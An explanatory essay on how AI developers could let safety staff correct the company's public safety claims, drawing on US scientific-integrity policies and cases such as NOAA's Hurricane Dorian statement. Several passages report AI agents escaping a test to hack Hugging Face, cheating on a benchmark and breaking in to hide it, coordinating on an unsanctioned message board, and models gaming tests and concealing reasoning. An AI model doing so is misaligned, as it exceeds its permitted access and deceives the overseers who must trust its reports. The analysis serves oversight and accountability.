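# Internal channels for safety staff to correct AI developers' public claims

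## What a correction channel is and why governments built them

Companies that build large AI models publish a good deal about the models' safety, including the tests they ran, the dangers they looked for, the safeguards they added and, after an accident, what went wrong. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, because the logs, the test data and sometimes the models themselves stay inside the company. The employees who did the testing can compare the published claims with their results, and sometimes they will think a claim is false. A correction channel is a set procedure through which staff can have their organisation's public statements checked against their findings and corrected. US government agencies have been writing such procedures for their scientists since about 2011 as part of their scientific integrity policies, which protect an agency's scientific work, and what the agency says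 about it, from distortion and pressure.

Ordinary editing can make a public claim stronger than the evidence supports, even if nobody lies. In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model and writes that it gave no meaningful help to testers who were trying to plan a cyberattack. The engineer who ran the test knows that a software fault cut short a third of the runs, and wrote at the time that the result was inconclusive. A writer dropped that caveat to shorten a paragraph, and a manager preferred the shorter version. The engineer could point out the problem but may not know whom to tell.

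### Safety claims and who writes them

A public safety claim is any statement an AI developer makes outside the company about its models' risks, its safeguards, its testing or an incident. The most formal claims appear in system cards and risk reports. Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report assesses the dangers a developer's models pose and gives the evidence. Less formal claims appear in blog posts about incidents, executives' interviews, social media posts and replies to journalists.

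David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in autumn 2026, led the writing of the safety reports, or system cards, that the company published with each major launch. That account comes from an essay quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit* says he did this for 12 frontier launches and also helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. When a system card is written this way, the testers' findings pass through at least one other person before they reach the reader. The complaint Mint reported was about OpenAI's pace and culture, and is not evidence that any particular card was wrong.

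OpenAI responded to the essay with a public safety claim. The company said that it was keeping its models from becoming "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. A spokesperson can issue such a claim quickly, but safety staff, the employees who test, study or manage the risks of the company's models, have to judge whether it is accurate.

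Promises can go wrong in the same way. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a Fortune report that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, never got the 20 percent of computing power that the company had promised it. A pledge of computing power is only loosely a claim about safety. But if Fortune was right, the team could see the shortfall from its own allocation before a journalist reported it to the public.

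### Publishing, whistleblowing and complaints lines

A correction channel is separate from the freedom to publish research, which is what people most often mistake for one. Scientists can be completely free to publish while the press office misdescribes their work, as happened at NASA in the 2000s. The agency's internal watchdog covered the case in the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008). According to passages reproduced in India Environment Portal's *NASA watchdog says press office distorted climate studies*, the investigators had no evidence that NASA had blocked or interfered with its climate scientists' research, but they concluded that the press office had misrepresented climate science to the public. The scientists had too little say over the news release about their work. A safety researcher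 at an AI company who may post papers but never sees the system card before it goes out is in much the same position.

Reporting lawbreaking to the authorities is a separate matter too. US law protects federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An overstated sentence about a test may be none of these. A disclosure to a regulator is also meant to lead to enforcement, which can take years, while the engineer in the invented case mostly wants the caveat restored. Sometimes the same facts will justify both, since a misleading safety statement may also break a law, so a sensible correction channel leaves anyone who has used it free to go to the authorities.

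That leaves the general complaints line, which takes bullying, expenses fraud and everything else. Whoever runs it will normally ask whether somebody misbehaved, which puts people on the defensive and is the wrong question for most disputed safety claims. Those claims need someone who can read the results to check whether the wording matches them. The National Science and Technology Council's *A Framework for Federal Scientific Integrity Policy and Practice* (2023), on which US agencies modelled their most recent round of policies, keeps these matters apart. Its definition of research misconduct covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism but excludes honest error and differences of opinion. It also calls for written procedures on several distinct subjects, including integrity complaints, differing scientific opinions and scientific communications.

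### Edited climate science and the first rules

The American rules grew out of complaints that political appointees were shaping what the public heard about climate research. James Hansen, a leading NASA climate scientist, complained of censorship in 2006. That September, fourteen senators asked for a formal investigation, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's summary. The investigators reported in June 2008 that from late 2004 to early 2006 the headquarters press office had handled climate change in a way that "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" the science, as quoted in ProPublica's *NASA Report Confirms Science Distortion*. News releases were inaccurate and contained too few facts. Some scientists told the investigators that they had censored themselves, and others had given up.

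The investigators found no credible evidence that senior NASA or administration officials had directed the press office to play down climate change. ProPublica attributes the interference to senior political appointees inside the press office. This matters for the design of a correction channel, because a few people between the scientists and the public were enough to interfere, and a rule aimed only at orders from above would have missed them.

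The House Oversight Committee ran its own inquiry, which had a more partisan outcome. Over 16 months it obtained more than 27,000 pages of documents, according to its announcement, *Oversight Committee Releases Report* (2007). The first finding in the full report, *Political Interference with Climate Change Science Under the Bush Administration* (2007), was that the White House had censored climate scientists. The committee approved the report on a party-line vote, according to AIP (2007), the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. Republican members replied in *Preliminary Minority Views on Draft Committee Report* (2007) that the majority had based grossly exaggerated claims on selected passages from two hearings, one deposition and one interview. The inspector general's account is safer to rely on because it came from an investigator inside the executive branch, who confirmed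 the distortion but declined to confirm the larger accusation.

On 9 March, within weeks of taking office, Obama (2009) told agency heads in *Memorandum on Scientific Integrity* that political officials should not suppress or alter scientific findings. Most of the memorandum's six principles concern general good practice, such as hiring on merit and using peer review. Under one, every agency should have procedures to identify and deal with cases where scientific information may have been compromised, which is the starting point for a correction channel. The president gave the White House science office 120 days to recommend details, but it took about 21 months, as a commentator complained in *The New Scientific Integrity Guidelines* (2011).

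John Holdren, the office's director, gave the details in December 2010. *Scientific Integrity* (Holdren, 2010) barred press officers from asking or directing federal scientists to alter their findings. Agencies were to present findings with their assumptions and uncertainties, set up a way to settle disputes over interviews and other public information, and report their progress within 120 days.

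Holdren's rule protects scientific findings better than it protects public accounts of them. A press officer who left a paper untouched but wrote a misleading release about it would have broken the standard on accurate presentation, but the memorandum gave the paper's author no right to see the release first. PEER, a group that supports environmental staff in public agencies, pointed to another gap. The ban named only political officials and public affairs officers, so non-scientist managers might still rewrite scientific documents for non-technical reasons, and agencies did not have to disclose those rewrites publicly. AI companies have no political officials, and the people likely to soften a safety claim there are managers, lawyers and communications staff, so PEER's objection matters more in a company than it did in government.

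The Interior Department issued the first policy under the memorandum in January 2011. It barred public relations staff from altering scientific results and applied to political appointees as well as scientists. The White House's *Scientific Integrity* lists twenty-four departments and agencies that eventually adopted policies, from NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency to the Marine Mammal Commission.

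Disputes continued after agencies adopted policies, and the best-known concerned an official hurricane statement in 2019. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, describes a political appointee's interference with the weekly reports of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an agency on the White House list. In January 2021 President Biden ordered every agency to adopt or update a policy, to publish a process for reporting, investigating and appealing alleged breaches, and to report the number of cases each year. Each agency also had to name a senior career employee as its scientific integrity officer, to run the policy and receive complaints under it. A task force that reviewed the existing policies reported in January 2022 that they varied considerably and that the government had no common definition of what they were protecting.

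### The 2023 framework

The January 2023 framework responded to that review. According to the White House, the drafters consulted 30 agencies and took comments from over 1,000 people and organisations. The framework contains a definition, a model policy that agencies may adopt in whole or in part, and measures for judging progress.

The National Science and Technology Council defines scientific integrity as "adherence to professional practices, ethical behavior, and the principles of honesty and objectivity" in conducting, managing, using and communicating science. It names inclusivity, transparency and protection from inappropriate influence as hallmarks. The definition matters for correction channels because it includes communication, which makes a misleading press release an integrity problem even when the study behind it is sound. The examples of inappropriate influence include misrepresenting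 the assumptions, uncertainties or probabilities in a scientific product, which fairly describes what happened to the engineer's caveat.

The model policy goes much further than Holdren on official communications. If a document relies significantly on a scientist's research, names the scientist as an author or represents their scientific opinion, the agency must offer that scientist the chance to review its scientific content before release. This provides most of a right to review and correct, meaning a scientist's right to see and amend an official statement that relies on their work before its release. The power to amend is less explicit and rests on a clause that bars officials from changing how a scientist's findings are presented without the lead scientist's agreement.

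The bans on altering findings now cover "agency officials, including public affairs officers", which closes much of the gap that PEER had found. The model policy also says that social media managers must correct errors in published posts when scientists point out mistakes about their work. It has no equally direct rule for published reports or press releases. For those, a scientist would have to allege a breach of the policy, and the agency would correct the record if it upheld the allegation.

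The agency's scientific integrity officer has to develop a separate, transparent procedure for staff to express differing scientific opinions. Employees who work substantively on the science behind a policy decision are encouraged to put any objection to the data, interpretation or conclusions in writing, with their reasons. If internal discussion does not resolve the dispute, the agency can put the question to its peer reviewers and publish the results. If there is no peer review, the objection goes into the papers that the decision maker sees. The council cites as an example the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's programme for differing professional opinions, which are formal written disagreements with an agency's technical position that the agency must examine and answer.

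This procedure applies to policy decisions, so a scientist who objects only to a press release would have to use the communications rules instead. A developer adopting this procedure would do well to cover both kinds of objection together, because the decision to release a model and the system card justifying that decision usually rest on the same test results.

Agencies had until September 2023 to finish their new policies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy adopted its own, the *Scientific Integrity Policy* (2023), in May. One of its guiding principles is that nothing should constrain scientists from voicing legitimate disagreement. Like the memoranda of 2009 and 2010, the policy states that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court. The reviewer at The Pump Handle thought the model policy was strong but its enforcement vague, because it required "appropriate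 consequences" for violations and left each agency to decide what those were. An executive order reset federal policy in 2025, so the framework is now more useful as a design than as a guide to what agencies do.

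## Deciding which statements and which staff are covered

The 2023 framework gives a right of review only to scientists whose own work or opinion a document uses. That test suits a report on a single study better than it suits a developer's public statements, because one sentence in a system card may summarize the work of five teams, and another may describe a decision that three people made in a meeting. A developer that sets up a correction channel therefore has to decide first which statements staff may challenge, who has standing to challenge them (the right to object and get an answer), and how wrong a statement must be before the company has to act.

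### Six kinds of claim

Developers' public claims about safety fall roughly into six kinds. The examples in the table are invented, and the last column is a proposal based on who is likely to hold the evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example | Can an expert finding contradict it? | Who should have standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured result | "Testers got past the safeguard in 3 of 200 attempts" | Yes, from the test logs | The author of the work, or a teammate if the author has left or would rather not object |
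| Summary of results | "The model is robust to misuse" | Yes, if the company ties the word to a measure | Anyone on a team whose results the summary covers |
| Account of testing | "Experts tested the model for six weeks" | Yes, from schedules, emails and logs | Anyone who took part, including contractors and outside evaluators |
| Account of an incident | "The fault affected one customer" | Yes, though facts may still be arriving | Any employee with evidence |
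| Forecast | "Our next model will be safe to release" | Not yet, but the evidence cited for it can be wrong now | The people whose work the forecast cites |
| Policy position | "Governments should not license AI models" | No, but a factual premise can be wrong | Nobody for the position; for a premise, whoever could challenge it on its own |

Claims about measured results are the easiest to check, since someone can open the logs and count. Summaries are harder. For example, OpenAI replied to David Robinson's essay by saying that it was keeping its models manageable. Robinson plainly disagreed, but the objection, as NDTV Profit reported it, was to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. Robinson argued that this allows periodic failures, which could become more serious as models improve. No single test result settles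 that argument. The people running a channel could still ask OpenAI what it measures when it judges a model manageable, and a tester could compare the answer with the results. If a company can't name a measure behind a word like "robust", it should present the claim as opinion.

Accounts of testing usually mix facts that staff can check with judgments that they can't. Futurism's *Whistleblowers Say OpenAI Broke Promise to Rigorously Test AI for Danger* relayed a 2024 Washington Post story about GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. Insiders told the newspaper that the company had squeezed the safety tests into a single week, and one said "We basically failed at the process." A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process". A member of the preparedness team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, said the schedule had been squeezed but dry runs beforehand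 had left enough time. Anyone with the testing calendar can check whether the tests took a week, but insiders disagreed about whether that amounted to cutting corners. A channel would have done best to get the dates and the dry runs published and leave out that judgment.

An OpenAI document on its safety approach implied that its handling of GPT-2, an early language model, differed from its present practice of releasing models step by step. In March 2025, Miles Brundage, who had worked on that release and had since left the company, wrote that OpenAI had in fact released GPT-2 incrementally, "with lessons shared at each step", according to Torbet's *OpenAI showing a 'very dangerous mentality' regarding safety, expert warns*. The release dates can settle most of this dispute. Brundage also complained that the document treated concerns as alarmist until somebody had overwhelming evidence of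 danger. That complaint was about attitude and belongs with the policy positions.

Staff often disagree about forecasts, and a correction channel can rarely settle who is right. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that Axios spoke to more than two dozen people about the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some thought the companies could fix the models' tendency to game their tests and conceal their reasoning, and others wanted training to stop. Neither group can yet prove the other wrong. But if an executive said "our researchers expect to solve this", the researchers could challenge the claim about what they expect, because they would know whether it was true.

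A correction channel can do little about a company's policy positions, though outsiders often complain about them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies with help from an expert panel, concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their stance on legislation. That may well be fair, but an engineer has no test log that would confirm or refute it. An engineer may know, however, that the company has stopped following a rule it still describes in public, which is a factual error the channel could correct.

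### The convalescent plasma claim

A case from outside AI shows how a plausible number can be misstated between analysis and announcement. On 23 August 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised emergency use of convalescent plasma, blood plasma from people who had recovered from COVID-19, to treat hospital patients with the disease. At the press conference, FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn cited a 35% improvement in survival and said that of "100 people who are sick with COVID-19, 35 would have been saved", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

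The 35% was a relative reduction, meaning a fraction of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. To get lives saved per hundred patients, it has to be multiplied by the number of deaths per hundred in the comparison group:

lives saved per 100 = deaths per 100 in the comparison group × relative reduction

| Deaths per 100 in the comparison group | Relative reduction | Lives saved per 100 |
|---|---|---|
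| 11.9 | 27% | 3.2 |
| about 14 | 35% | about 5 |
| 100 | 35% | 35 |

The first row uses the death rates in FlowingData's *FDA commissioner corrects his misinterpretation of reduced mortality* (2020), which were 11.9 per hundred among patients who received plasma with low antibody levels and 8.7 among those who received high levels. The difference is 3.2 deaths, or 27% of 11.9, so the 35% can't have come from these rates. The second row works backwards from an estimate by Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, in FDAnews' *Hahn Walks Back Statements on Convalescent Plasma's Effectiveness*. Lurie put the benefit at about 5 patients per hundred, which is 35% of roughly 14. The last row shows that Hahn's sentence would have required every patient in the comparison group to die.

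The multiplication doesn't fix a second error. The study compared stronger plasma with weaker plasma and had no untreated group, so it could not show how many people plasma saved compared with ordinary care.

Medical experts objected at once. Hahn apologised on Twitter the next evening, writing that the criticism was "entirely justified" and that "the data show a relative risk reduction not an absolute risk reduction", as quoted in PBS NewsHour's *FDA chief apologizes for overstating plasma effect on coronavirus* (2020). The apology was fast and unusually frank, but it gave no replacement figure and did not mention the missing control group. Michigan Public (2020) called the explanation opaque to anyone who had not been following the story. The authorisation could still stand after the correction. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner, thought plasma was "probably incrementally helpful" and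 met the legal standard for emergency use. Correcting a claim does not mean reversing the decision, and a company that treats every challenge to a system card as an attack on the release will get fewer challenges.

### How wrong a statement has to be

Any channel should cover false statements like Hahn's. Overconfident statements and statements that mislead by omission are harder cases.

Overconfidence is easiest to see with numbers, so here is an invented example. A developer asks testers to get past a model's safeguards using one type of trick, and all 300 attempts fail. The company's blog post announces that the safeguards "cannot be broken". Suppose each attempt succeeds with some fixed probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all 300 fail is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 0.0099. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the test supports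 an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. (Statisticians use a shortcut, the rule of three: after n attempts without a success, the bound is about 3/n.)

Attackers can still get through when the success rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the testers would have had a 74% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound also applies only to this type of trick, used by people about as skilled as these testers. If the 300 attempts were small variations on ten prompts, they were not independent, and the real bound is higher. And if a software fault spoiled a third of the runs, as in the engineer's case above, only 200 count and the bound rises to about 1.5%. Without accusing anyone of lying, a tester could ask for the accurate wording, which would be that none of 300 attempts of this type succeeded,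 suggesting a success rate below about 1%.

Omission is harder to judge because each sentence in a statement may be true. In July 2026 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a hacking test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's first account, on 21 July, described models so focused on solving the test that they took its solutions from Hugging Face's database, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. OpenAI attributed the attack to two of its models. A week later it added that an agent had also got into accounts on four other services, as TAG24's *OpenAI reveals cyberattack caused by rogue AI agent was worse* reported.

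On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). About 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, not one or two as previously believed, and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The new reports also traced the incident's origins to May and gave a different motive. According to iTnews, the agents had already cheated on the test and broke in to learn how to hide it.

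A statement that mentions "two models" can be true when hundreds of agents run on them, but few readers would picture hundreds. One of the outside investigators had read OpenAI's first post and assumed that a few agents had broken out separately. The investigator writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* of starting work with "a fundamentally incorrect conception" of what had happened. This suggests testing a statement for omissions by giving it to an informed person who has seen nothing else, asking what they think happened, and comparing the answer with the records.

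This does not show that OpenAI misled anyone on purpose. OpenAI says it disclosed the incident the day after it began working with Hugging Face on it, and its staff may not have known the scale by then. A channel should therefore judge a statement against what the company knows now, without first asking who was to blame. Otherwise an account that was honest in July but badly out of date by mid-August would not qualify for correction.

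Anthropic's accounts of its own incidents also changed. After scanning 141,000 transcripts, it first reported three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the scan, which relied on AI agents, missed a fourth case that staff found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company also wrote that real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped it find the problem sooner, which a reader could take to mean that it had no such monitoring. It later told Reuters that it had real-time monitoring but had not used it for this kind of threat, because of a misunderstanding with a partner (Singh, *OpenAI finds more rogue AI agent escapes during internal investigation*). In the same article, OpenAI disputes parts of Reuters' reporting without saying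 which details it considers inaccurate. Nobody inside or outside the company can check such a denial, so a channel should require both a staff member's objection and the company's answer to identify the disputed sentence.

If a company has said nothing about an incident, a correction channel has nothing to correct, and staff would need some other rule about disclosure. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI's agents also made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki about coding, and that the company chose not to disclose this because it considered the episode similar to ones it had already shared. OpenAI added that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such events. The channel does apply once a company implies that its account is complete. An OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro that the company had not identified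 other activity matching the severity or scale of the Hugging Face attack, and an employee who knew of such activity could challenge that statement.

### Facebook's research on teenagers

Companies also issue corrections saying that their own researchers' findings mean less than they seem to. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that Facebook's researchers had found Instagram harmful for a sizable share of teenagers, particularly girls. Facebook replied that the newspaper had mischaracterised the research. On 29 September it released two of the slide decks with a company annotation on each slide (Raychoudhury, 2021, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*). Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, argued that the slides were "created for and used by people who understood the limitations of the research". The release came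 shortly before Facebook's head of safety was due to testify to the Senate, according to Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health*.

Some of the annotations make fair scientific points. In Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, the company notes that fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answered the questions about body image and Instagram, and that labels such as "mental health" reflected respondents' perceptions, not clinical assessments. A reader of the newspaper's story would want to know both. But the caveat about sample size applies to that deck, and Facebook's researchers had also surveyed tens of thousands of people in 2021 and matched their answers to data on time spent in the app.

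The disagreement was largely internal. Researchers had described the work one way to colleagues, and the company described it differently to the public. Researchers may have overstated their results on the slides, and management may have understated them afterwards. Either way, the people who ran the study should have standing to object to annotations on their slides, because these are public claims about their findings. A company that annotates its own research could ask the researchers whether they accept each note and publish their answers.

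One annotation also shows why a channel needs a minimum threshold. Facebook correctly pointed out that the report covered 22 "hard life moments", not the 23 given on the slide, but the error hardly matters. A sensible threshold limits the channel to corrections that would change what a reader believes about a risk, a safeguard, a test or an incident, and leaves the rest to ordinary proofreading.

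### Who may object

It seems better to let any employee object who can point to a specific record, and then to ask the work's author for a written view before anyone decides. Allowing only the author to object would leave objections to the person who knows the result best, and would keep several thousand employees from contesting minor wording. But the author may have left, may be afraid to object, or may have written the misleading sentence.

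Developers wrote their published rules mostly with misconduct and danger in mind. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, agents and the extended workforce, which includes contractors. It is less clear about which concerns it covers. It defines an AI safety concern as a good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm. Its examples include a model that produces misleading outputs and gaps in launch processes, but not a misleading statement by the company. The list is only illustrative, so an employee could still try to report such a statement. However, the compliance team that reviews the concern asks whether the right people made a decision with sufficient information, which is a reasonable way to review a launch but not the accuracy of a statement.

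The Future of Life Institute scored companies out of ten on whether they protect staff who report deliberate deception of the public, regulators or evaluators, suppressed test results, or inadequate disclosure of risk. Anthropic, Google and Meta got 10, OpenAI got 2, and the other five got 0. These scores rate policies and companies' own survey answers, so they are weak evidence of how a company would treat a real objection. Most of the item also concerns deliberate acts, and the people involved in the plasma and 300-attempt cases may not have intended to deceive anyone. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, points out that Anthropic's policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. It would therefore not cover a false statement that broke none of those rules.

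AIWI also reads Anthropic's policy as open to research partners and organisations that evaluate its models, and there is a good case for including them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI later misdescribed what they found or how much they saw, they would notice before most employees did.

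Companies are most likely to leave out former employees. Brundage had left before disputing the GPT-2 account. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that in autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, which the researchers called a pretext. Either way, two people who could have checked OpenAI's public account of the attack against the evidence no longer work there. A rule could let former staff challenge statements about work they did for a year or two after they leave, without giving them access to new information.

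### Which media the rule must name

A rule that covers only formal publications would have missed the plasma error, because Hahn said the 35% figure aloud and it appears nowhere in the FDA's authorisation. System cards and risk reports are the obvious documents to name, followed by incident posts on a company blog and any later updates to them. Companies also make claims in other places. OpenAI defended its silence about the wiki in a post on X, revealed important details of the Hugging Face attack in a talk at a security conference, and answered ITPro by email. The Future of Life Institute graded Meta partly on a questionnaire in which Meta described reporting rules the company was still developing, and the institute then published that description.

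The policy should list testimony separately, because lawmakers compare it with whatever else they learn about a company. In 2024 the US lawmakers Warren and Trahan wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a "discrepancy between your public comments and reports of OpenAI's actions", and cited remarks to a Senate committee. State lawyers now make similar comparisons. *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state sued both in June 2026, alleging that they had concealed serious risks while marketing ChatGPT. No court has yet upheld the allegations. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief". Safety staff, by contrast, know the test results but may never have seen the statements.

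That is especially likely with investor documents. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI filed papers for a stock market listing in June 2026, a few days before news broke that several states were investigating possible harm to its users. Such filings describe risks and safeguards to potential investors, and securities law penalises misleading ones. Lawyers and bankers draft them, often under strict secrecy, so safety staff may first read the passages about their own work on the day the filing becomes public. A company can at least send each technical passage to the team whose work it describes before filing. It can't do that for a live interview, so the right to object to spoken claims has to start after the executive has spoken.

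## Review by the responsible scientists before a statement is published

False statements are easiest to fix before anyone outside the organisation reads them. A press office can send each draft to the people whose work it describes and let them correct it. Organisations differ in what those people can do if the press office disagrees with their corrections. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that runs the National Weather Service, has one of the strongest rules on paper, because a single scientist can stop a release.

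### NOAA's right to review and correct

Section 8.01(b) of NOAA's scientific integrity order of March 2024 gives scientists who do original work the "right to review and correct any official communication" that cites or refers to it. The check is meant to catch errors introduced during clearance and editing, such as the loss of the engineer's caveat. If the scientist rejects the description of the work, the order's next sentence bars NOAA from publishing any communication that relies on it.

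Scientists can correct a text that cites their work even in passing, but they can veto it only if it relies on their work, and only over how it describes that work. A fisheries biologist could block a press release that misreported their cod survey, but not one that reported the survey correctly and then announced a catch limit the biologist thought reckless. In an AI company, the same rule would let the engineer insist on mentioning the software fault, but would give them no say over whether to release the model.

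Other clauses in NOAA's order support the scientist's right of review. Policy and communications staff may review only the non-technical parts of a scientific product. The right appears in the code of ethics for managers, so a manager who ignores it risks a finding of misconduct. In an emergency, NOAA may leave out the assumptions behind a finding as long as it says so, but the order has no emergency exception to the scientist's review.

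The order also sets no deadline for that review. It provides for time limits only on the approval of research papers, so a press officer has no guidance on what to do when the scientist is at sea for a month. The Commerce Department, NOAA's parent, also has its own communications rules. Under those rules the head of the agency gives final approval to certain written material, according to the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *A Quick Guide to the NOAA Scientific Integrity Policy*. The fund, a nonprofit that gives scientists legal help, warns that staff may not know which policy prevails. It also criticises NOAA for not setting out the consequences of a breach.

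### Hurricane Dorian

NOAA had a weaker version of this rule in 2019, when its leaders broke it. Late that August, Hurricane Dorian was moving west across the Atlantic towards the southeastern United States. President Trump posted a tweet that overstated the danger to Alabama. Local people called the weather service, and on 1 September its Birmingham office tweeted its forecast again, which showed no meaningful threat to the state.

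On 6 September NOAA published an unsigned statement that many people read as a rebuke to the Birmingham forecasters. Nobody had shown it to them first. *NOAA Leaders Clash Over Hurricane Dorian Scandal* (Thomas and Schwarber, 2020) describes a phone call, a meeting later that day and strong pressure from the Commerce Department. Neil Jacobs, NOAA's acting head, told investigators that the call, at about 3 a.m., had left the impression that disobeying would be "a fireable offense".

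Jacobs and Julie Roberts, NOAA's director of communications, did not think a statement was a good idea. They twice proposed removing the reference to the Birmingham office, but it stayed in both times, and they released the statement as NOAA's own.

Between 9 and 11 September, NOAA's scientific integrity officer received four complaints, from Craig McLean, the agency's acting chief scientist; Jane Lubchenco, a former head of NOAA; Carl Childs, a scientist in its emergency response division; and Paul Tonko, a Democratic congressman who was sponsoring a bill on scientific integrity. The officer judged that an outside body should investigate and engaged the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA). NAPA's *Independent Assessment of Allegations of Scientific Misconduct* describes the task as deciding, on a preponderance of the evidence, whether NOAA staff had broken the policy and whether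 they did so intentionally, knowingly or in reckless disregard of it.

NAPA's panel reported in March 2020 with three findings:

- NOAA's leaders had not broken the policy by telling forecasters to send press enquiries through the communications office, since a coordinated approach is normal during a major storm.
- Jacobs and Roberts had broken it by failing to involve the Birmingham office in a statement about the office's own work.
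- They had broken it again by developing and issuing the statement, which the panel thought was driven by outside pressure and might discourage other staff from giving their scientific opinions.

The decision then fell to Stephen Volz, who ran NOAA's satellite service and had no direct connection to the events. On 15 June, Volz (2020), in *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*, accepted all three findings. He added that removing the reference to Birmingham "may have avoided the policy violation". If the right to review depends on a statement mentioning the work, a press office can avoid review by contradicting the scientists without naming them. A developer copying the rule would do better to give the right to anyone whose findings a statement uses or contradicts, even if it doesn't mention them.

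### Jacobs's objections

In *Review of NAPA's Findings Regarding Scientific Integrity*, Jacobs denied any violation. He argued that the policy covered research and forecasting, and that a tweet about a forecast was far removed from either. Volz rejected this, saying that the policy applies equally to journal papers, press releases, website posts and tweets. But the wording gave Jacobs some support, since the policy did not explicitly mention agency statements of this kind, and the panel itself recommended that NOAA amend it.

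Jacobs also pointed out that the panel had never shown the statement to be false. Weather models gave a small chance of some impact on southeast Alabama, and he described the statement as an attempt to reconcile that probability with the forecasters' plain message about risk. Yet he had told the panel that the Birmingham forecasters were right about how to convey the risk to the people of Alabama. A technically accurate statement can still leave residents with a worse idea of their danger, and the forecasters could have explained this if anyone had asked them.

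He then objected that the policy defined misconduct as an intentional circumvention of the scientific process, but the panel had applied a looser standard from the accompanying handbook. He asked how someone who had objected and been overruled could have acted with intent. Volz answered that the two still chose to publish. An AI company can avoid most of this argument by asking whether the right people checked the text and whether it is accurate, and leaving blame to a separate process.

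Jacobs's practical objection is harder to answer. He wrote that, under the panel's reading, the Birmingham office would have needed clearance from the National Hurricane Center before tweeting its own interpretation of the center's forecast. Thousands of employees would have to approve every mention of their work, and a scientist could not publish a criticism of a colleague's study without that colleague's permission.

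A simple fix for the last problem is to exclude research papers from the rule and apply it only to what the organisation publishes in its own name. NOAA's 2024 order already puts research papers through a separate review. The number of sign-offs is a real burden, which an AI company could reduce by approving a passage once and letting anyone repeat it word for word. A communications officer who wanted to shorten the passage or make it livelier would have to go back to the team.

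### The officials who drafted the statement

NOAA's policy binds only people at NOAA. Senior Commerce officials had drafted the statement, according to the panel's report as Jacobs quotes it, but the panel could not interview them or make findings about them. Volz concluded that the record was complete enough for a decision about Jacobs and Roberts. But the outcome was lopsided because the policy covered the two people who had tried to soften the statement and not those who had pressed for it.

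Volz recommended that Commerce adopt its own scientific integrity policy, train its political and career leaders, and agree in writing with NOAA that NOAA owns the scientific content of weather statements while Commerce may comment on policy. Commerce now has a scientific integrity policy, and the version in force since August 2026 applies to political appointees. Under it, allegations against people who report directly to the secretary's office go to the inspector general.

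AI companies have similar gaps. A rule that binds the research division and the press office may leave out the chief executive, the board, outside lawyers and a public relations agency. A laboratory inside a larger group, such as Google DeepMind, also has a parent company that speaks for it. The simplest remedy is to require the same approvals for every statement published on the company's behalf, whoever drafts or publishes it.

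### What followed for the people and the rule

The panel's report recommended no penalties, and nobody at NOAA received one as a result of it. McLean was disappointed and wrote that integrity includes "knowing when to say no, and be prepared to walk away", as Thomas and Schwarber report. Roberts had already moved to another part of the Commerce Department in December 2019.

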